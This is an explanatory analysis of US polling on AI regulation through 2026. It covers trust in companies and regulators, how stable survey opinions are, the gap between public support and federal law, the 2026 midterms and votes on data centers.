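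Distrust also varies by age. In Gallup's June poll, 56% of adults under 35 had very little confidence in large technology companies, compared with 27% of those 55 and older. A survey of young adults will therefore show less trust in technology executives than a survey of all adults.

The Tech Oversight Project (2025) reported that 50% of Americans disapproved of Altman and that his net rating was –36 points. This means 14% approved of him and about 36% did neither. The group campaigns against large technology companies, so it has a reason to lead with disapproval.

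These results are a reason to be cautious about Quinnipiac's question, which named no one. About a third of adults don't know who Altman is and half don't know who Amodei is, yet only about 2% gave no answer when Quinnipiac asked about AI leaders. Some respondents may have been thinking of Musk or Zuckerberg, and others may have been expressing a general view of rich executives.

A company can also have a better reputation than its industry's leaders. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic ranked 15th among the 100 most visible brands in that year's Axios Harris reputation poll. The poll also found that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

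### Doubts about the regulator

In January, Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government to regulate AI. CBS News found similar doubt in May, when two-thirds of adults doubted government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. Neither poll asked the same question about AI companies, but Pew asked about both the government and companies. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares the results with those from 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

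| Not too much or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Doubts about the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 points among Republicans after Donald Trump returned to office. People seem to be judging the current administration as well as the government's general ability to regulate technology. Fox's results fit this explanation, since the few groups in which most people were confident included MAGA supporters (57%) and Republican men (55%).

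The total for companies stayed at 59% while the parties moved apart, so opinions can change even when the total doesn't. Fox reports that its result has been largely consistent since 2023, but there may have been similar offsetting shifts between the parties.

Voters can also lack confidence in regulation because they expect Congress to do nothing or because they expect it to ruin a promising industry. The first fear is probably much more common. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% said it had done too much.

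### Wanting rules without trusting the rule-makers

Many people want the government to regulate AI even though they doubt it will do it well. In late winter 2026, 57% of Democrats told the Annenberg center that the federal government, rather than the states, should take the lead on regulating AI. Pew found at about the same time that 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If both polls are accurate, at least 31% of Democrats held both views.

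A larger survey, published by Anthropic (2026), shows the same combination among all Americans. YouGov interviewed 51,993 people aged 16 and over online in late 2025. While 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, and 19% trusted state and local government. At most 39% therefore trusted either level of government, so at least 32% wanted government involvement but trusted neither level to make those decisions.

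These views are compatible. People may want restaurant inspections because they don't trust every kitchen, and may prefer a mediocre inspector to none. Some rules also depend less on a regulator's skill. In Anthropic's survey, 47% of respondents chose making AI companies legally liable for harm as one of the three best ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity. Courts could enforce much of that liability without a new agency.

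People can also view government regulation of AI differently from the government's own use of it. Harbath reports that more voters disapproved than approved of each government use of AI in the Rainey Center's poll, although most wanted presidential candidates to have a plan for regulating AI.

### Would people trust an independent body?

In several polls, people trust independent experts more than companies or governments. In Anthropic's survey, less than half of respondents (43%) trusted experts to make decisions about AI, but only 15% trusted AI companies, the lowest share for any group. Anthropic had no obvious reason to want such a poor result for its own industry, but the preference for experts suits the company because it has proposed mandatory independent safety tests.

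Trust also seems to depend on how a poll describes an institution. Only 20% of respondents in Anthropic's survey trusted international bodies. But when Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, "international scientific organizations" were among the top three choices, with national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations. Technology companies came fourth. The word "scientific" may have helped, as the public has more confidence in science than in most institutions. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents likewise trusted university researchers most in 2018.

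One in five of Bryson Gillette's respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, so no expert will satisfy everyone. The share was slightly higher, at 26%, among the quarter who knew most about what AI can do. Those who knew least were the most likely to favor letting technology companies decide.

The preference for experts is weaker when people choose who should write the rules. In the CNBC survey of young adults, 40% chose the federal government, 36% an independent expert body and 8% no regulation, according to Internet Info Agency's *Survey* (2026). The government's 4-point lead could be due to chance. Fox's December question about who should oversee AI did not include an independent body as an option. Balara notes that women and younger voters leaned toward the technology industry, while men and voters 65 and over preferred Congress. Younger voters' preference for the industry is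 surprising given how few young adults trust technology companies, but they may have trusted the other choices even less.

When Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards, which 86% supported, it didn't specify who would write them or check that companies followed them. Someone would have to appoint an independent body's members and pay for its work. If Congress or the president did so, people might come to see the body as part of the government they distrust. A new agency may also be less popular than the rules it enforces, as the AI Policy Institute found when it polled Californians on SB 1047.

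## Are these settled opinions?

Pollsters count a guess the same as a considered judgment. In Quinnipiac's 86%, someone who has followed AI for years counts the same as someone who first thought about independent safety standards when an interviewer mentioned them. A politician deciding how much that 86% matters would want to know how many of those people would give the same answer next month, or after hearing opposing arguments.

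### Opinions formed during the interview

The classic evidence that many survey answers are unstable comes from the political scientist Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Between 1956 and 1960, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

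Converse thought many people were answering almost at random. If 30% of people have firm opinions and 70% answer at random, all of the first group and half of the second will take the same side twice, which makes 65%, or 13 in 20. The third interview supported this explanation, because people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their second answers would have predicted the third better.

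This two-group model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. It fitted answers to the other questions less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds. People who had brought up the subject themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers. Converse called the people with real opinions on an issue its "issue public", and none of the eight he examined included a clear majority of voters. His critics replied that most people do have stable opinions, and that vague questions make those opinions look unstable.

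Some people will even give an opinion on something that doesn't exist. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati published a survey that asked about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law they had invented. The University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a note on a story in that magazine, reports that about a third of respondents took a side. When the researchers began by asking people whether they had an opinion on the act, only about one in ten went on to take a side.

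Many people who are asked about a law they don't know seem to guess what it's about and then answer according to their party or their trust in government. Quinnipiac's respondents also had to imagine what independent safety standards for AI would involve, so their answers may reflect whether they want someone to check AI companies more than what they think of any particular system of checks.

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) argues that most people have reasons for both sides of an issue. When an interviewer asks a question, people average whichever reasons come to mind, and the ones they have thought about recently are more likely to come to mind. Their answers can therefore change from one survey to the next without being random.

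A 1987 study interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. Interviewers asked half of them to say what came to mind before they answered questions on jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans. On each subject, about three-quarters of this group showed some sign of being torn. One teacher wanted more government spending in May, saying schools were in crisis, but in June wanted cuts, saying government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

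Opinions can also look less stable than they are. Zaller and Feldman report that in 1980, interviewers asked the same people twice, six months apart, about relations with Russia and about government services. Only about half gave the same answer both times, but just 13% switched sides on Russia and 10% on services. The others who changed their answers moved into or out of the middle or "unsure".

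Many Americans see both benefits and harms in AI. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025, about using AI in science and technology. About 70% agreed that it would have harmful unintended outcomes and 52% that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth agreed with both. 66% thought it would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 59% thought it would cross boundaries that should not be crossed. The same person could sincerely give quite different answers to a question that mentions new medicines and one that mentions rogue agents.

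### The same people, four months apart

The best way to test whether these opinions last is to ask the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) describes a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted from 17 February to 20 March. Of these, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Over the next ten years, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, 17% a positive effect, and 32% an equal mix of good and bad.

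The center asked these questions again from 16 June to 19 July. The last column below covers only the 1,241 people who took part both times, with the 95% range in brackets.

| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in points, same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Government has done too much | 8% | 8% | −0.6 (−3.1 to +1.9) |
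| AI will have a negative effect on the country | 42% | 39% | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% | 61% | +12.5 (+9.0 to +16.1) |

The first three changes are small enough to be due to chance. But a total can stay steady even when many people change their minds, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Individuals in Converse's surveys also gave unstable answers to questions on which the totals could have stayed the same.

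The Annenberg Public Policy Center therefore also calculated the correlation between people's first and second answers, which measures how well the first predicts the second. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect prediction, and 0 would mean that the first answer was no help. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centers.

These figures are higher than Converse's results would suggest. In his two-group model, a correlation of 0.64 would mean that roughly 64% of people had firm opinions, compared with 30% on his typical question. The comparison somewhat favors the AI result, because the AI surveys were four months apart, while Converse's were two years apart. The 0.64 also covers only 1,089 people, apparently because the center left out anyone who was unsure in either survey, and those people probably have the least settled opinions.

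Part of the remaining instability may have little to do with opinions. When people reported how often they had used AI in the past month, the correlation was 0.66, barely higher than for the question about AI's expected effect. Some had started or stopped using it, but others may have chosen "a few times" in March and "many times" in June though their habits hadn't changed. Converse's critics would expect vague answer options to produce this kind of error.

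The center didn't publish a correlation for the regulation question, so many people could have moved in and out of the majority even though it held steady at two-thirds. Some indirect evidence suggests that respondents weren't answering at random. In the first survey, 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect said the government had done too little, compared with 57% of those who expected good and bad equally and 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. Random answers would have produced about the same percentage in each group.

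Opinion on data centers, by contrast, moved 12 points in one direction between March and July. Random answers can't explain that, since they would mostly cancel out. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%, while the share who were somewhat opposed fell slightly. Many people must have learned or experienced something in those months that made them more opposed, although the surveys don't show what it was.

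### What happens when people hear both sides

Another way to test an opinion is to give people information and opposing arguments before they answer. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a questionnaire that does this. Researchers at the University of Maryland gave it to 1,202 adults from online opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August, and it took about 20 minutes to complete.

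Respondents first read what AI can do, including detecting tumors early and adding trillions of dollars to the world economy. They then read about its dangers, including some experts' fear that AI programs could become uncontrollable, which others find exaggerated. For most of the proposals, respondents also rated arguments for and against before saying whether they were in favor.

The first proposal would make AI programs pass tests before anyone could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. The government or an independent body would run the tests. Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each of the five arguments for the proposal convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each of the five arguments against it convincing. In the end, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it.

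The table gives the results for all six proposals. The last column gives the share who found the strongest opposing argument very or somewhat convincing. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video.

| Proposal | All in favor | Republicans | Democrats | Strongest argument against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test decision-making AI before use | 79% | 84% | 81% | Officials would add their own bias: 69% |
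| Audit such AI once in use | 78% | 82% | 78% | None given |
| Give the government training information on request | 74% | 77% | 76% | A judge should decide: 66% |
| Label deepfakes | 80% | 83% | 81% | Restricts free expression: 57% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 83% | 78% | They have good uses: 56% |
| Treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 74% | 75% | 77% | Existing treaties are enough: 64% |

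At least 48% of respondents favored the tests even though they found the argument about biased officials convincing. Steven Kull, the program's director, told the University of Maryland (2025) that people are wary of regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI".

The program asked for people's positions only after the briefing. Without an earlier figure to compare with the 79%, there is no way to tell whether the arguments raised support, lowered it or had no effect. The exercise shows only that large majorities were in favor after reading serious objections.

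Supporters also had more vivid arguments. They could point to a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud, some of whom lost their homes, while opponents mostly warned in general terms about cost and bureaucracy. The tests would cover programs that make decisions about individuals, so the result is weak evidence of what people think about limits on the most powerful AI systems.

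Differences by education count against the idea that people were simply agreeing with whatever they read. In the 1982 experiment on men and women in politics, a one-sided statement had the largest effect on people with the least education. But in the Maryland exercise, 93% of people with postgraduate degrees favored testing, compared with 75% of those with a high school education or less.

A deliberative poll would supply the missing comparison. Researchers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the original survey questions. A second group that skips the discussions shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. The Maryland exercise had the briefing but none of the other steps.

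### Can arguments and party leaders move people?

Researchers can measure the effect of one argument with a message experiment, a split-ballot experiment in which only one group reads the argument. The Maryland ratings are weaker evidence, because people can find an argument convincing without changing their position. The ratings still give some idea of which arguments appeal to people.

The argument that testing would hurt innovation convinced 60% of respondents, but it evidently didn't outweigh the case for testing. Arguments about catastrophe did no better than arguments about ordinary harm. The prospect of a drone swarm killing thousands of people in a city convinced 81%, and the false accusations of benefit fraud convinced 84%.

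Arguments about China may be more likely to change minds, because fewer people already have an opinion. In Annenberg's first survey, 30% were not sure how AI would affect American competition with China. In the second, only 7% were unsure about AI's effect on jobs, and 58% expected it to be negative. Converse also found that answers became less stable as subjects became more remote from people's lives. But it isn't clear which way arguments about China would move opinion. The 43% who expected a negative effect on competition could have meant that the United States would fall behind or that the rivalry would become more dangerous.

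Party leaders can influence people who haven't studied an issue by showing them which side their party is on. The Maryland exercise showed little sign of this. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the White House had recently published a plan that recommended against government regulation of AI. Republicans were still slightly more likely than Democrats to favor testing. But the survey didn't remind them of the White House's position, and many had probably never heard of the plan.

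Questions that name politicians produce much larger gaps. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 65 points. When it asked, without naming anyone, whether the government had done too little, the gap was 24 points. People answering the first question were judging politicians as well as policy, so the difference between the two gaps doesn't measure how far a leader's endorsement would move them. The 65-point gap was the smallest among the issues in the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

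The partisan gap on regulation did not widen between Annenberg's two surveys. The share saying the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. The figures for independents are less reliable. Annenberg first reported that 72% of them wanted more regulation, but its later tables give 61% for the same survey, perhaps because it had changed who counted as an independent.

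Zaller's later work offers a possible reason why Republicans didn't follow the White House. His 1992 book described public opinion as largely shaped by messages from political leaders, but he later wrote that it had understated the force of opinions that leaders cannot easily shape. Opposition to a nearby data center may be one of these, since people can form it without advice from Washington.

In September, after both Annenberg surveys had ended, Trump came out against slowing AI development, so the surveys can't show whether Republicans adopted his position. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the Republicans in a new survey about Trump's position, then asking all of them whether they support a slowdown.

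### Which opinions look firm?

The general wish for more government oversight looks firm. About two-thirds of Annenberg's respondents, including majorities of both parties, wanted it in both surveys. In the Maryland exercise, support for specific rules remained after people read the objections.

People are less decided about how strict the rules should be. In April 2025 the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked whether the government should strictly regulate AI, and 58% agreed, 17% disagreed and 24% chose neither. The Maryland researchers also had people rate each proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". For testing, 79% were in favor and 70% gave a rating above 5, so at least 9% favored a proposal they considered no better than tolerable. Those people might be easy to win over to a weaker one.

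Opinions are even less settled on who should regulate AI. In Annenberg's first survey, only 1% were not sure whether the government had done too little, but 33% were not sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Opinions about little-known institutions are probably the easiest to change. Most people probably had no view on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before the AI Policy Institute described it, so a different description could well have produced a different majority.

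## Why has such large support led to so little federal law?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump announced that the leading AI companies had agreed to regulate themselves. The next day, Quinnipiac reported that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards. No federal law required this, and Claims Journal describes the companies' promises as a substitute for new federal rules. This gap between opinion and law has several possible causes, and the best supported is that most people who want AI rules care more about other issues.

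### What the companies promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced AI.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe the main promises. Each company will set up "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether they work, and have a board committee review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him saying the companies would be "policing each other".

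The accord's external auditor checks controls that the company designed, whereas the independent standards in Quinnipiac's question come from outside the company. The accord is also voluntary, so it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. If a pollster asked only whether people support "independent checks" on AI companies, supporters of the accord and supporters of a strict law could both say yes.

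The signatories left open the possibility of a law. They signed a text stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was "still under discussion".

### What three states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of the most advanced AI. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill from the same senator, Scott Wiener.

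| Measure | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two | Required every year from 2028 |
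| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls and a board committee | Promised, not required |

A safety framework describes how a company tests for dangers and limits them. These laws make companies disclose their frameworks but mostly let them decide what the frameworks require. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

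State laws make the lack of federal law matter less. Companies usually release the same model across the country, so people in Texas can read a framework that California made a company publish. But members of Congress can also cite the state laws as a reason not to hurry.

Congress has considered stopping states from regulating AI. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that in the summer of 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a deal with Senator Ted Cruz on a moratorium on state AI regulation, then backed out less than 24 hours later. In one of the clearest votes in Congress on AI rules, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, leaving states free to regulate.

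### Most people put other issues first

*Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress in September 2026, up from 7% in December. The figures come from Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Far more people named inflation and the cost of living (60%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (38%). These three figures add up to more than 100%, so people could name several priorities, yet most still did not name AI.

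Other pollsters asked voters to choose a single issue. An October NBC News poll found that 3% considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In a survey of November voters, about 4 in 10 chose the economy and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about 3 in 10 for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI.

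The NBC News exit poll seems to contradict these results. In it, 56% of voters called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in deciding how to vote, according to *The AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI (Gage, 2026).

| Poll, 2026 | What people did | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator, September | Named several priorities | 16% |
| NBC News, October | Chose the most important issue | 3% (AI data centers) |
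| NBC News exit poll, November | Rated how much AI and data centers affected their vote | 56% crucial or major |

The difference between 3% and 56% comes mostly from how the questions were asked. A voter can call any number of issues a major factor, but can choose only one as the most important. Mentioning data centers also adds people who worry about their electricity bills but have no opinion on safety testing. The 56% is therefore weak evidence that voters were thinking about AI safety standards.

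The 3% could be too low a measure of AI's importance, because someone who fears losing a job to AI might choose the economy. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, makes a similar point about electricity prices. It argues that anger about data centers adds to general anger about the cost of living, the leading concern in the NBC poll.

Polls taken before the election ranked the issues in much the same way. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Gallup's respondents gave top priority to the economy, health care and the war with Iran. In Pew's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026), 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote.

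A politician can lose more votes by supporting a very popular proposal than by opposing it. Suppose that in a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 86,000 support AI safety standards and 9,000 oppose them. If 2% of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, a member of Congress who votes against standards loses 1,720 votes. If 20% of the opponents would change theirs, a member who votes for standards loses 1,800. A poll's headline result of 86% support and 9% opposition doesn't show how many people on either side would change their vote over the issue.

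### Parties, rival bills, lobbying and the president

Neither party has a large lead on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, Democrats led by only 23% to 21%, and 39% trusted neither party. Labow also reports that 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI. A party gains most from raising an issue on which voters already prefer it, so leaders of both parties had reason to talk about other issues. Few voters thought either party was focused on AI. In Navigator's poll, 19% said this of Trump and Republicans in Congress, and 13% said it of Democrats in Congress.

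This explanation is weaker than it first appears, because an issue that neither party owns is also an opportunity. Democrats also led by 13 points on Quinnipiac's question, which did not offer "neither" as an answer. Agreement between the parties may be as much of an obstacle, since a candidate can't win many votes with a position that the other candidate shares. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to tell AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

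Supporters of AI rules also disagree about which rules they want. A poll can count them all together, but Congress has to agree on one text. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act, while Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed halting advanced AI development. Legislators must also decide how far a federal law should override state laws (preemption). Someone who likes California's law may prefer no federal law to one that overrides it. The 77% who told Quinnipiac that companies should slow down or stop could also split over a bill that only slowed development, though many of those who wanted to stop would probably accept it as better than nothing.

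Technology companies lobby heavily. In what appears to be the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. These totals can't be counted as spending against regulation, because they cover every subject the companies lobbied on, including taxes and exports, and because Anthropic has argued for some safety rules.

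Campaign money backed both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Much of it went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs that aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. But by Gage's count, super PACs that favored tighter control of AI had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, while those opposed had spent $27.9 million. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to one of the pro-regulation networks.

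Money can influence legislators even when nobody spends it. Leading the Future, the main network against strict rules, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It ended the campaign with more than $20 million left. A member of Congress who expects such a group to fund an opponent might quietly drop a bill, and the group's influence would not appear in spending records.

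The most obvious obstacle is President Trump, who wants AI to spread through the country unfettered, according to Claims Journal, and has made it a centerpiece of his plans for investment and jobs. His party controlled both houses of Congress in 2025 and 2026, so its leaders had little reason to send him a bill he disliked. But his opposition can't explain why Congress also passed no law requiring safety standards in 2023 and 2024, when Joe Biden was president and polls already showed large majorities for regulation. The low priority that voters gave AI can help explain both periods.

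### How often does policy follow opinion?

Large majorities often fail to get the laws they want. *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, covered 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002. When about 80% of the public favored a change, the federal government adopted it within four years only about 43% of the time. By that measure, the lack of a federal law on AI standards is not unusual. Pollsters also began asking about AI rules in large numbers only in 2023, so four years have not yet passed.

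Gilens and Page then tried to separate the influence of people with middle incomes, people near the top tenth of incomes, and organized interest groups. Once they took the other two groups into account, the preferences of middle-income people had almost no effect on policy. Affluent people and interest groups both had substantial influence.

Critics have challenged this second finding more than the first. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien noted that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, affluent people got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015), Omar Bashir noted that Gilens and Page's model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. A model that leaves so much unexplained is weak evidence that ordinary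 people have no influence.

It is also unclear whether rich and middle-income Americans disagree about AI rules. Quinnipiac found in April 2025 that people in high-income households were much more optimistic about AI, but people can be optimistic about AI and still want rules for it. In the University of Maryland's exercise, the people with the most education were the most likely to favor testing AI before use.

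State governments also often depart from majority opinion. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated public support for 39 policies in every state and found that state policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. States were still much more likely to adopt a policy where support for it was higher, and policy followed opinion more closely on issues that got more public attention.

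Lax and Phillips had to estimate opinion in most states from national surveys, which introduces some error. A mismatch between majority opinion and policy also may not be a failure of democracy. If 60% of people mildly favor a policy and 40% strongly oppose it, a legislature that rejects it may be giving reasonable weight to how much people care. This argument is weaker for AI safety standards because few people oppose them, but pollsters seldom measure how strongly those opponents feel.

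The study also found that state policy follows the dominant party more closely than voters' opinions would justify. AI policy has fit this pattern so far. In polls, voters in both parties support AI rules, but Democrats governed all three states that passed laws on the most advanced AI.

### What voters did in November 2026

Democrats won the 2026 midterm elections by a wide margin, with at least 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients. Any claim about AI's effect on the elections has to account for that result.

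Gage describes how the main campaign groups did. One of them, Public First, is not the polling firm of the same name.

| Campaign groups | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One federal law that overrides state AI laws | Lost its three main competitive races |
| Public First | Binding rules for developers of the most advanced AI | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
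| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Make money from the AI industry a political liability | All the candidates they opposed lost |

A candidate's party predicted the election result much better than the AI group backing the candidate did. Among the candidates whom Gage names as having support from an AI group on either side, all five Democrats won and ten of the eleven Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. Supporters of regulation still claimed victory, with Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

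The perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together is also less impressive than it looks. They count 11 defeats, but that includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people defeated were Republicans, and Gage herself warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the groups' money from that of the Democratic wave.

Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer newsletter), judges that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale says that many factors drove the results, but that AI stood out as a newly prominent issue. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives AI more weight and concludes that opposition to data centers helped shape key races.

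These judgments are easier to reconcile if AI changed what candidates talked about more than it changed who won. According to WilmerHale, candidates in both parties campaigned on jobs lost to AI, higher utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Those subjects are closer to daily life than the danger of losing control of advanced AI, and a new Congress could act on all three without setting safety standards for the most advanced models.

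Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's support. His victory is not a test of public opinion on AI either, since he ran as a Democrat in San Francisco.

### Votes on data centers

Voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers in November. According to Gage, they went against the industry in 40 of them, in ten states, although Reason counts two exceptions instead of one. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report that voters in Edgewater, Florida, added a ban on data centers to the city's charter.

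Nearly every restriction passed, which is what would happen if opposition everywhere were as high as earlier polls found. In September, 58% of Navigator's respondents and 72% of Quinnipiac's opposed a data center in their own community. But local measures usually reach the ballot in places where people are already fighting a project, so the results don't show that a typical town would vote the same way. The number of measures that passed also doesn't show whether the polls had the size of the majority right, because a measure passes with 51% of the vote as well as with 80%.

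Voters have had no comparable chance to decide on AI safety standards, so nobody knows how well the 86% support in Quinnipiac's poll would hold up in a campaign. The vote could be much closer, as it was on background checks for gun sales in 2016. More than 80% of Americans told pollsters that year that they supported checks on private sales, but in November a measure to require them passed in Nevada with just over 50% of the vote and failed in Maine with 48%. Opponents had campaigned hard against both measures, and voters were judging a detailed law instead of a general idea. AI standards might do better, since the industry has fewer devoted supporters than gun owners' groups do, but they would be very unlikely to get 86% of the vote.

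Data centers are a much easier target for political action than AI models. A data center is a large building at a known address, and local governments can already refuse it. People who live nearby know who would be affected. Navigator's respondents worried most that data centers would use too much energy and raise utility bills (44%) and use up scarce water (38%). Electricity bills also tie data centers to the cost of living, voters' top concern.

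Opinion changed quickly as a result. In Boudreau's figures, opposition to a local data center rose from 32% to 58% between December and September, and strong opposition rose from 17% to 36%. The share who named AI as a priority rose by only 9 points over the same months.

Ballot measures also let people vote on an issue without voting against their party. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. The United States has no national referendum, so supporters of federal AI standards have to rely on candidates, whom people choose for many reasons.

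Candidates did notice the data center issue. Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard lines on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Climate Power says an exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The group wants politicians to believe that the issue wins votes, so its figure needs support from a neutral pollster. But Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to the magazine Reason. Perhaps they gained little because their Republican opponents had turned against data centers too.

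Local restrictions could slow AI development, even though many voters supported them for other reasons, such as protecting their water supply. Hashim cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data center capacity, which companies need to train and run AI. Some of these votes may therefore have done more to slow AI than poll answers in favor of slowing it.

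### The Congress of January 2027

The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both houses. Hashim expects it to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act within months, one that requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He argues that Democrats will need fewer compromises and that the defeat of Leading the Future's candidates will make legislators less afraid of the industry's money.

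Even with 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, Democrats would still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least five Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Democrats would then need 34 Republican votes in the House and 12 in the Senate, assuming that every member voted.

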